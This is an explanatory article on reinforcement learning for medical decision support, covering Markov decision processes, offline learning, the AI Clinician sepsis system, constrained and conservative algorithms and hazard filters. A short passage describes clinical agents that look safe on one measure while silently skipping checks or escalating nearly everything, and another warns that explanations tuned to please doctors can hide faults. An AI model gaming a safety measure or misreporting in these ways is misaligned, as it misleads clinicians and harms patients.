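# Reinforcement learning for decision support: safety, explanation and verification

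## How does reinforcement learning produce advice, and what must that advice satisfy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a rule for making a series of decisions from their outcomes. It suits problems where each decision changes the situation that the next one must deal with, such as adjusting a drug as a patient's condition changes or balancing supply on a power grid. The program sometimes acts on its own, but in decision support it recommends an action and a person decides what to do. Much of the research on this advisory use comes from medicine. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 46 studies of treatment decisions from 2014 to 2024, most of them in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health.

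People who receive such advice want it to be safe and want to know the reasons for it. To make it safe, researchers limit what a program may learn, filter out risky recommendations, and use mathematical proof. To explain it, they use charts, simplified models and decision rules short enough to read. Achieving one goal does not guarantee the other, since a program can recommend a harmful dose and still give a clear and convincing explanation.

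### States, actions and rewards

Most of this work describes the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In a toy problem with invented numbers, a patient's possible states are low blood pressure, stable blood pressure and serious harm. Serious harm is an absorbing state, which means no action leads out of it. At each step, a doctor can wait or give a small or large dose of a drug that raises blood pressure.

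| State now | Action | Chance of stable next | Chance of low next | Chance of harm next | Q-value (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wait | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 5.89 |
| Low | Small dose | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 8.03 |
| Low | Large dose | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 7.13 |
| Stable | Wait | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 9.04 |
| Stable | Small dose | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 8.95 |
| Stable | Large dose | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 5.31 |

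"Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances in each row depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the patient got there. This is a strong assumption for real patients, because it holds only if the description of the state includes everything in the patient's history that still affects what happens next.

A reward is a number that scores each step. In the toy problem, a step that ends in the stable state earns 1, a step that ends in low pressure earns 0, and a step that enters harm earns −10, after which there are no more rewards. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, set here to 0.9. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and learning means searching for the policy with the highest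 expected return.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return of taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each action to the values available one step later:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the present state, a the action, s′ a possible next state and r the reward on the way there. The sum runs over the next states, and the maximum over the actions a′ available in them. In the toy problem the best Q-value is 9.04 from the stable state and 8.03 from low pressure. For a small dose at low pressure the right-hand side is therefore

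0.60 × (1 + 0.9 × 9.04) + 0.38 × (0 + 0.9 × 8.03) + 0.02 × (−10) = 8.03,

which is the value the calculation began with. When all six rows of the table agree with one another in this way, the equation is solved. The best policy is to give a small dose when pressure is low and to wait when it is stable. In the stable state the margin is thin, 9.04 against 8.95, and an estimation error of a tenth of a point would reverse the advice.

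The result also depends on the reward. If the designer had scored only whether pressure was stable at the next step, with no penalty for harm, the large dose would score higher at low pressure, with a 0.85 chance of success against 0.60, despite carrying five times the risk of harm. Frommeyer and colleagues count defining the reward among the main obstacles to clinical use. Survival, side effects, cost, quality of life and how easily a patient can keep to the treatment all matter, and what helps in the short run can do damage later.

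Solving the Bellman equation directly requires the transition probabilities. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, does without them. It keeps a running estimate of every Q-value and corrects one estimate after each observed step:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for a small dose at low pressure is 5, the best estimate in the stable state is 8, and α is 0.1. A patient receives the small dose and becomes stable, for a reward of 1. This step implies a value of 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is 3.2 above the estimate, so the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 5.32. If the next patient on the same dose comes to harm, the step implies a value of −10, and the estimate drops to 3.79. Over many patients, these fluctuations average out.

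### Learning by trial and learning from records

Q-learning usually gathers its own experience by trying actions, including some that look inferior, because it has no other way to learn their effects. On a hospital ward, that would mean giving patients doubtful doses to learn from the results.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) classify learning methods by where their data come from. An online method learns from the steps its latest policy takes. An off-policy method also reuses stored steps from earlier policies, but continues to collect new ones. Offline reinforcement learning uses only past records and has no contact with the real system until training ends. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy, which in medicine is usually the doctors' own practice. Zhao (2026) writes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning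 in Healthcare* that most reinforcement learning in healthcare is offline because unsafe exploration is unacceptable there.

Records show only the results of what doctors did. A new policy leads to combinations of state and action that the records barely cover, a problem that Levine and colleagues call distributional shift and place among the central difficulties of the field. In the toy problem, this can lead to dangerous advice. Doctors seldom give a large dose to a stable patient, so suppose the records hold five such cases. The true risk of harm is 20 per cent, but the chance that all five patients stayed well is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If they did, an algorithm that took the risk to be zero because it saw no harm in those five cases would give the large dose a Q-value of 10, above the 9.04 for waiting, and would recommend it to every stable patient.

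Doctors also choose treatments for reasons that the database leaves out, and adding more records of the same kind does not fix this separate problem. Zhao notes that in intensive care, the sickest patients receive different treatments, and the record only partly captures why. A strong drug can then look harmful because doctors gave it to people who were already dying.

### The AI Clinician

This literature often discusses the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis that a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, and the AI Clinician recommends a dose of each.

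The team started from 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital. For each admission they extracted 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments received. The data covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, in four-hour steps.

- **States.** A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state. Two absorbing states stand for discharge and death.
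- **Actions.** The team divided each treatment into five levels: none, and four bands that each hold a quarter of the non-zero doses. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 combinations.
- **Rewards.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100 at the end of the record, and one who had died earned −100. Nothing else counted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a late death weighed almost as much as an early one.

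The team built the model from a random 80 per cent of the admissions. They counted how often each action had led from one state to another and converted the counts into transition probabilities. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which confined the policy to treatments that doctors had used with some regularity. They then used policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between computing the values of a policy and improving it, to find the action with the highest Q-value in each state. They repeated the procedure 500 times with different selections of the data and kept the version with the highest pessimistic estimate of its value (the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval) on the held-back admissions.

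The finished policy is in effect a table with 750 rows. A computer matches the patient to the nearest group, looks up the action and displays the median dose of the band. Critics dispute the team's estimate of the policy's benefit, but its design has several limits either way. Two patients in the same group get the same advice, however else they differ. The highest vasopressor band covers every dose above 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A patient who survives with ruined kidneys scores as well as one who recovers fully. A cutoff of five also still lets through the five lucky cases of the toy problem.

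### Advising a person

Reinforcement learning systems in healthcare differ in how much authority they have. Some only generate hypotheses for research, some advise clinicians, and some control devices. Zhao argues that the evidence should be stronger the more immediate and irreversible the action. An autonomous controller runs the same policy that engineers tested. But when a system advises clinicians, they accept, modify, delay or ignore its recommendations, so a joint policy of human and machine determines the treatment patients receive.

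Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, worked out what follows from this. In their model a person follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise falls back on existing practice:

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × existing practice

Their example shows that following the advice only some of the time can give a worse result than either existing practice or the recommended policy. The recommended policy opens with an unfamiliar treatment that works well if the right second step follows. Existing practice never uses that treatment, and the doctor's usual second step after it is a bad one. With a discount factor of 0.5, existing practice has a return of 0.50 and the recommended policy, if followed throughout, 0.55. A doctor who follows the advice half the time gets 0.275. Following it nine times in ten gives 0.455,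 and the advice beats having none only when the doctor follows it more than 95 per cent of the time. In other examples the loss can be arbitrarily large.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose building θ into the optimisation to find the policy that works best as advice. When people follow advice too rarely, that can mean recommending what they already do. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) applies the idea to Q-learning, for settings where a human decision-maker has final responsibility. Both approaches bear directly on safety, because a sequence of doses that is safe only when completed is hazardous if someone may stop halfway.

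A person may also be right to refuse advice, because they may know things that the data omit. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended box sizes without accounting for goods that fold or compress, and workers fitted some orders into smaller boxes than it had recommended. They also cite a field experiment at a car parts retailer, whose merchants overrode 71 per cent of a tool's recommendations. Overriding reduced profitability by 5.8 per cent on average, but raised it for products early in their sales life, for which the tool had little history.

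AI advice can sway people too. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 written cases each. Doctors who saw a suggestion from the AI Clinician prescribed fluid at rates that differed on average by 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw the same case without it. There is no agreed correct dose for such patients, so the experiment cannot show whether the suggestions improved the prescriptions, but it does show that a doctor's approval is not an independent check on the advice. Following advice that one should have rejected is called overreliance.

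### What "safe" can mean

Papers in this field use the word "safe" for several different guarantees, and a policy can meet one while failing another.

The most common requirement is a limit on expected harm. The designer assigns a harm score to bad events and requires the average total score over a course of treatment to stay below a threshold. The average reveals little about individual patients, because an average of one hour of dangerously low pressure per patient could mean one hour for everybody or a hundred hours for one patient in a hundred. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a limit of this kind and states that its method does not keep every course within the limit. The method does guarantee, with high probability, that the average stays below the threshold for every policy tried during learning. A reader could easily mistake that probability for a patient's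 chance of staying safe. According to Zhao, limits of this kind may be insufficient for clinical use wherever a rare violation is severe.

A stricter designer can limit the probability of harm itself. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a separate type of constraint: the chance that total cost exceeds a threshold must stay below a stated level. For a patient in the toy problem who starts with low pressure, the chance of harm over six steps is 3.6 per cent under the best policy, 12 per cent if the doctor gives a large dose whenever pressure is low and otherwise waits, and 31 per cent if the doctor always waits. Of these three policies, only the best satisfies a 5 per cent limit.

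*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose costs so that a limit on the average cost also limits the probability of entering an unsafe state. Leaving discounting aside, if patients spend fewer than 0.05 steps in unsafe states on average, the chance of entering one must be below 5 per cent, because everyone who enters spends at least one step there. However, a policy can satisfy the probability limit and still break the limit on the average. If one patient in a hundred enters an unsafe state and stays for ten steps, the average is 0.1 steps, although only 1 per cent of patients are affected. A method that enforces the average will therefore reject some policies that satisfy the probability limit.

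An even stricter approach is to exclude harm altogether. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a version in which total cost must stay within its limit with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds versions that forbid any visit to a set of unsafe states, or that set a limit at every step, even during training. No policy can exclude harm for a toy patient with low pressure, since every action there carries at least a 2 per cent risk. A designer can still exclude specific actions, such as a large dose for a stable patient. Zhao advises against expressing such exclusions only as large penalties in the reward, because gains elsewhere can outweigh them. With a penalty of 10, one serious harm counts the same as ten stable periods, so optimisation can favour a policy that causes the harm but gains more than that elsewhere.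 Any exclusion of harm also depends on the accuracy of the environment model, the description of how states change after actions. For example, a model built from the five lucky cases would support a valid proof that large doses never hurt stable patients.

Finally, "safe" can mean no worse than current practice. On a ward where doctors always wait, the policy of large doses at low pressure passes this test, with 12 per cent harm against 31 per cent, but still fails the 5 per cent ceiling. On a ward that already gives small doses, it fails both tests. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's adherence-aware recommendations are guaranteed to be no worse than current practice if their model of the patient and of the doctor's behaviour is correct.

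Whichever sense a designer picks, someone has to decide which events count as harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns about systems that look safe on one measure. A program that reviews repeat prescriptions could ask fewer questions and silently skip the kidney function check. One that assesses emergencies could catch every dangerous case by escalating nearly all cases. One that requests every available finding before deciding would cause delay. A safety specification, the precise statement of what must not happen or how often it may, therefore has to cover inaction and needless intervention too. In the toy problem, for example, waiting at low pressure is as dangerous as giving the large dose.

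### What an explanation is for

Different people need explanations at different times, and a doctor at the bedside needs help with one case. Prescriptions took around 80 seconds each in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, so an explanation must be short enough to read in that time and help the doctor decide whether to accept this dose for this patient. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* proposes displaying four things: the findings the system requested, the evidence that changed its recommendation, what was still unknown when it made its final recommendation, and whether other plausible findings would have led to a different decision. Such explanations are meant to help people reject bad advice.

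A hospital committee deciding whether to adopt a system has to audit the whole policy, including what it recommends across all kinds of patients. Even a good explanation of one dose reveals almost nothing about the other 749 rows of the AI Clinician's table. Simple policies have an advantage here because, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet observe, decision-makers value rules they can understand and audit. Frommeyer and colleagues ask whether clinicians can really use a tool if they cannot say what inputs it used or what reward it was trained to maximize.

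Engineers use explanations to find faults, so a strange explanation can be more useful to them than a sensible one. Several doctors in the study by Nagendran and colleagues said that the variables the system listed as important did not seem physiologically plausible. A doctor may ignore the advice for that reason, but an engineer would investigate, because either the policy relies on some quirk of the records or the explanation misdescribes the policy. To tell which, the engineer needs to know how faithful the explanation is, meaning how well it reflects what actually determines the output. Zhao cautions that plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness. An explanation tuned to please doctors could hide the fault the engineer is looking for.

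After a patient has come to harm, investigators need to know what data were available at the time of the decision, which version of the policy was in use, what appeared on the screen and what the doctor did with it. They need this whether or not the law requires an explanation. Zhao recommends that evaluations record how a system presents its advice, how users can override it, how long they take to respond and how the organisation escalates problems, and investigators need much of the same material. Someone has to save these records at the time, because an explanation computed months later from an updated policy describes advice that the doctor never saw.

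## How is safety built in while a policy is learned?

Training the policy is designers' first chance to prevent harm. They can penalize dangerous outcomes in the reward, set a limit on harm that applies regardless of reward, or make the algorithm less likely to choose actions that rarely appear in the records.

### Penalties in the reward

Take the toy patient with low blood pressure and look at a single step. The rewards are as before, except that serious harm now costs c points instead of 10. The expected rewards are:

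- wait: 0.20 − 0.10c
- small dose: 0.60 − 0.02c
- large dose: 0.85 − 0.10c

Compared with the small dose, the large dose adds 0.25 to the chance of success and 0.08 to the chance of harm, so it is the better choice whenever the penalty for harm, c, is below 3.125. With c at 3, the best policy gives every such patient the large dose, and 10 per cent come to harm. With c at 3.2, it gives them all the small dose, and 2 per cent come to harm. A designer willing to accept a harm rate of 5 per cent cannot reach it by adjusting c, because the best policy switches every patient from one dose to the other at the threshold.

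The threshold also depends on the patients. On a ward where the small dose stabilises only half of them, the large dose scores higher until c reaches 4.375, so a penalty of 4 produces opposite advice on the two wards. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, found this problem with six simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25 per cent. A single fixed penalty left two robots over the limit and the other four far under it, one of which earned almost no reward.

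A penalty also has to cover the right outcomes. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained two policies on records of 47,144 intensive care stays. Both policies recommend hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The reward for one counted only reported pain, while the reward for the other also included a penalty for death up to 30 days after discharge, weighted ten times as heavily as pain. Training kept both policies close to the doctors' usual doses.

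In held-out stays, patients died slightly more often when their doctors dosed more like the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.119) and less often when they dosed more like the other policy (−0.316). The two policies differed most for patients with several illnesses, for whom the pain-only policy raised opioid doses and restricted propofol, while the other cut opioids and relied more on propofol. The correlations do not show that either policy would change mortality, since doctors treat sicker patients differently, so agreement with a policy partly reflects how ill the patient was. But they do suggest how a reward that ignores what happens after patients leave the unit can favour doses typical of patients who die later.

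### A limit on harm

A constrained MDP keeps harm separate from reward. Each step produces both a reward and a cost, and the task is to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d,

where d is the designer's limit. In the toy problem, serious harm costs 1, everything else costs 0, and d is 0.05. The designer no longer has to decide how many stabilised patients one harm is worth, only how much harm is tolerable.

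Many algorithms for this task use the Lagrangian, which turns the limit back into a penalty but leaves the algorithm to find its size:

L = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier and cannot go below zero. As *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) explains, maximising L for a fixed λ is ordinary reinforcement learning with a combined reward, so existing algorithms can do it. Training then alternates between two steps. The algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, then measures the policy's expected cost and updates the multiplier:

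new λ = max(0, λ + η × (expected cost − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls otherwise, and the step size η sets how fast it moves. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) applies the same rule to problems where only part of the true state is observable.

In the toy problem, λ starts at 0 and η is 10. The best policy at first is the large dose, which exceeds the limit by 0.05, so λ rises by 0.5 a round. After seven rounds λ reaches 3.5, above the threshold of 3.125, and the policy switches to the small dose. The small dose is 0.03 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.3 a round until the large dose is the best policy again. From then on the algorithm repeats a cycle of eight rounds, three with the large dose and five with the small one.

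Three rounds in eight is 37.5 per cent, which is also the share of patients who get the large dose under the best policy within the limit. That policy chooses those patients at random and gives the rest the small dose, so average harm is 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 2 = 5 per cent. It stabilises 69.4 per cent of patients, against 60 per cent for the small dose alone.

In constrained problems, the best policy often chooses some actions at random. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that policies which always take the same action in the same state are not optimal for these problems. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a text on algorithms for Markov decision processes, the best policy under L constraints chooses its action at random in up to L states.

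No fixed penalty singles out the right mixture. At λ = 3.125 the two doses score the same, so every mixture of them does too. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where no weighted sum of rewards leads to the desired policy. They make the multiplier part of the state and keep updating it while the policy runs, which would reproduce the eight-round cycle in the toy problem. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead looks for deterministic policies, which involve no chance. It adds a regularisation term so that the policy converges instead of cycling. For the toy patient, the best deterministic policy is to always give the small dose, which lowers the success rate by 9.4 percentage points.

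Tessler and colleagues update the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each penalty. Three of their six robots finished under the 25 per cent limit. The other three finished slightly over, at 25.2, 26 and 26.7 per cent.

### What an average limit means for one patient

Suppose two patients with identical readings arrive on a ward that uses the mixed policy, and the system randomly recommends a large dose for one and a small dose for the other. The large dose carries a 10 per cent risk of harm, twice the limit, although the policy meets the limit exactly on average. A note on the screen that the policy keeps average harm to 5 per cent would be true, but a doctor would probably misread it as the risk of this dose. There would be no clinical reason to give a doctor who asked why this patient should get the large dose.

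The average also holds only if doctors follow both kinds of advice. If they accept every large dose but replace half of the small doses with waiting, harm rises to 7.5 per cent. A hospital that cares about each patient's risk has to limit the risk of each recommendation, which here allows only the small dose.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define individual harm differently. A treatment harms a patient if the outcome is worse than the same patient would have had under a reference treatment. In their example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but on average leaves half the patients worse off than medication would. Surgery at the first point and medication at the second gives 29 and leaves only a quarter worse off. Their method subtracts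 a penalty for this harm rate:

utility = outcome − β × probability that the patient does worse than under the reference treatment

Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient, so that probability cannot be calculated from records alone. In the toy problem, the share of patients with low pressure who would do worse on the large dose than on the small one could be from 8 to 15 per cent, depending on whether the same people tend to do badly on both doses. Li and colleagues assume a correlation between the two outcomes, and recommend repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values because the true one cannot be estimated from the data. In simulations, their method reduced harm while keeping outcomes relatively high.

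### Caution about actions that are rare in the records

The calculations so far used the true probabilities, which an offline algorithm does not have. Suppose 1,000 records of stable patients contain 900 decisions to wait, 95 small doses and the five lucky large doses from the earlier example. With a penalty of 10 for harm, the average one-step reward in these records is 0.95 for waiting, 0.89 for the small dose and 1.00 for the large dose. The true value of the large dose is 0.80 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.20.

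Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual training loss that pushes down the values of such actions:

loss = α × average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ] + ½ × average of [ Q(s, recorded action) − target ]²

The second part fits the Q-values to the records, with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state as the target. In the first part, the logarithm is a smooth version of the highest Q-value in the state. Minimising it lowers high values, while subtracting the Q-values of recorded actions holds up those that doctors often chose. For a simple table of Q-values, the net effect is

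Q = target − α × (share of choices a policy based on these Q-values would give the action ÷ its share in the records − 1)

With α at 0.01, the estimated value of the large dose falls from 1.00 to 0.51, that of the small dose falls to 0.86, and that of waiting rises to 0.96, so the algorithm now recommends waiting. The estimate for the large dose is still far above its true value of −1.20. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the method does not overestimate the value of the policy as a whole, but this guarantee does not extend to each action. A hospital should therefore not display these Q-values as cautious estimates of what each dose would achieve.

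The penalty depends on how common an action is, not on how many cases there are. Fifty large doses among 10,000 records would incur the same reduction as five among 1,000, although fifty good outcomes in a row would be much stronger evidence than five. Designers can lower α as data accumulate, because the guarantee then holds with a smaller α. Levine and colleagues warn that the method tends to underestimate values too much, which can hide a good treatment that doctors seldom use.

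Implicit Q-learning avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions at all. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, split the work into three steps:

1. Estimate a value V(s) for each state from the Q-values of the recorded actions, using an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to values above it. With the setting τ at 0.9, a Q-value above V counts nine times as much as one equally far below.
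2. Fit each Q-value to the reward plus the discounted V of the next state. This averages over the next states, so one lucky outcome does not count as proof of a good action.
3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each a weight of exp(β × (Q − V)), so that better actions count for more.

For the stable patients, V is 0.950, close to the value of waiting. With β at 3, the share of large doses rises only from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. The five lucky cases do little damage only because there are so few of them. The algorithm still gives the large dose the highest estimated value, so a high enough β would make the policy recommend it.

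A more direct approach is to count the records for each combination of state and action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) sets a minimum count. If an action has fewer records than that in a given state, the new policy copies the probability with which doctors chose it. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the actions with enough records. With a minimum of 20, the policy for stable patients keeps the large dose at 0.5 per cent and waits in the other 99.5 per cent of cases.

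Laroche and colleagues prove that the learned policy is, with high probability, at least about as good as the policy behind the records. This guarantee is relative to current practice, and the learned policy keeps the doctors' rare mistakes along with their rare good ideas. A variant can lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it, so it could drop the large dose entirely. This variant lacks the proof, but it did even better in their safety tests. For a table the size of the AI Clinician's, the formula they start from requires about four billion records of each state-action pair to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, a policy no more than 10 points worse than the doctors'. In practice, they treat this minimum number of records as a setting to tune.

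### Recent work on safer offline learning

Conservative algorithms stay close to the records, which does not help if the records were distorted before training. Researchers usually group hospital data into equal time steps first, often of four hours. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined insulin treatment in real intensive care records. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell into the same step, the grouped data usually showed the change as coming first.

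They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator with irregular gaps between decisions. When trained on the original timings, conservative and implicit Q-learning both outperformed the policy that had generated the data. With four-hour steps, both did worse than that policy, and estimates made from the same processed data did not show this. The simulator is simpler than a ward, and its gaps between decisions were random, whereas doctors act faster when a patient deteriorates. The result still matters for sepsis research, where four-hour steps are standard.

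Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, argue that conservative Q-learning guards only against unusual actions, although a series of ordinary doses can also lead a patient into a condition that the records barely cover. Their method trains a classifier to recognise familiar combinations of condition and treatment, then solves a constrained MDP with one limit on leaving the familiar region and others on medical safety costs. Using sepsis records, they estimated that mortality would be 78 per cent lower than under the doctors, but they did not test the method on patients.

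Their guarantee also calls for caution. When two of its settings differ by 0.01, the formula gives 95 per cent confidence in the boundary of the familiar region from 13 records, which is hard to believe for data on critically ill patients. The proof applies to a classifier built from polynomials, but the experiments used other kinds. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) has a similar gap. Its theorem guarantees safety with high probability when the algorithm estimates a safety margin from data, but the experiments use a constant margin.

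*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds a penalty to implicit Q-learning that grows with the distance between a case and its ten nearest neighbours in the records. On sepsis data, agreement with doctors rose from 75 to 86 per cent in the last steps of treatment but fell from 69 to 64 per cent over all steps. Doses of both drugs also moved slightly further from the doctors'. Agreement near the end is also an odd measure of safety, because a policy scores higher if it matches the last treatments of patients who died.

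### Learning which treatments to avoid

Records may be too thin to reveal the best treatment but still good enough to identify some bad ones. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, look for dead-ends, states from which a patient will die whatever doctors do next. They train two neural networks, both without discounting. For one, the only reward is −1 at death, so its ideal Q-value, with the sign reversed, is the lowest probability of death that remains possible after a treatment. For the other, the only reward is +1 at recovery, which provides a second check. A policy is "secure" in their sense if

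probability of choosing the treatment ≤ 1 − lowest possible probability of death after it

This requirement is weak. If the toy problem ended after one step, a policy could meet it while giving stable patients the large dose 80 per cent of the time. The networks are more useful for raising warnings when a value passes a threshold.

Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on records of sepsis patients and tested them on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. A day before death, the strict threshold flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to dying patients, with a false positive rate of 0.6 per cent. Two days before death, it classed 2.7 per cent of the dying patients and 0.2 per cent of survivors as being in a dead-end. If those rates apply to the whole test group, that is about eight people who died and five who lived. A doctor who took the flag literally would give up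 on patients who could recover. Fatemi and colleagues warn against that use, and the threshold corresponds to an estimated 25 per cent risk of death. They did not test the networks at another hospital or ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments.

*Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) applies related ideas to antimicrobial drugs that treat sepsis but can damage the kidneys. Its system learns separate values for benefit and harm and predicts eight outcomes for each drug, including death, dialysis and septic shock. It warns doctors when a patient's state passes a safety threshold and advises against high-risk drugs. If one patient later needed dialysis and another did not, the system gave the first a higher risk about 92 per cent of the time; the equivalent figure for death in intensive care was 85 per cent.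 These figures measure prediction and do not show that patients would do better if doctors avoided the drugs, since doctors may reserve the most toxic ones for the worst infections.

### Retraining the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined hazards for the AI Clinician, measured them and retrained the system. They followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a safety engineering method that ties each requirement on a learned component to a hazard in the surrounding system. With clinical experts and the medical literature, they defined four scenarios that cover too little and too much of each drug. In the table, blood pressure is the mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough sign of how much fluid is in a patient's body.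 Both are in millimetres of mercury.

| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Decision points in that condition | Clinicians made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid | Blood pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
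| Highest fluid dose | Blood pressure 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated, central venous pressure 15 or more | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than clinicians in every scenario except the third, where the difference was not statistically significant. The team then added a penalty to the reward for each hazardous decision in the records and retrained the policy with Q-learning. They settled on a 30-point penalty by trial and error, and it was enough to change the policy.

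Across all 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous choices, the original policy 20,079 and the retrained policy 18,929. The retrained policy made 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians and about 6 per cent fewer than the original. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that doctors had left untreated. Its estimated value was 90, against 99.5 for the original and 0 for the clinicians. Part of the drop reflects the new penalties. The scale ends at 100, so an estimate of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives, which is a reason to doubt the estimates.

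The policy became safer by these definitions but still recommended a hazardous action in 1.9 per cent of cases. Unlike a filter, a penalty leaves the action available. If survival still earned +100 and death −100, an apparent gain of more than 15 percentage points in the chance of survival would outweigh the 30-point penalty.

Some of those actions may have been right, because the labels are open to dispute. Doctors have no agreed cutoff for low or high blood pressure, and Festor and colleagues call central venous pressure a poor proxy for fluid volume. Some patients need unusual treatment. After certain brain haemorrhages, for example, doctors deliberately raise blood pressure above normal. The team tried to exclude patients whose active treatment had stopped, but expected that some dying patients with untreated low pressure remained in the data. In the first scenario, patients who received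 "unsafe" decisions tended to be less sick, so doctors may have chosen to tolerate low pressure in people who were otherwise doing well. The team's definition classed more than half of the clinicians' decisions in that scenario as hazardous, which could mean that care was poor or that the definition leaves out something doctors could see.

Festor and colleagues used the same four definitions of a hazardous decision to penalise the policy in training and to test it afterwards, so some improvement was to be expected. They did not check whether patients fared worse after decisions labelled hazardous. The 12 per cent reduction therefore measures how well the policy follows four expert rules, and the number of patients it would spare from harm is unknown.

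## Can unsafe recommendations be blocked before they are shown?

A policy penalized for hazardous actions in training can still recommend them, but a filter can remove them before the doctor sees them. In a dosing system, the policy ranks the possible doses, the filter removes those that break a rule or carry too much risk, and the doctor sees the highest-ranked of those left.

### Fixed rules

The simplest filters are fixed rules, such as a maximum dose or a ban on combining two drugs. The four hazard definitions that Festor and colleagues turned into penalties would also work as rules. They would cut the rate of hazardous recommendations to zero, since each leaves other doses available. A pharmacist can read and check such a rule, and applying it doesn't require estimating a probability.

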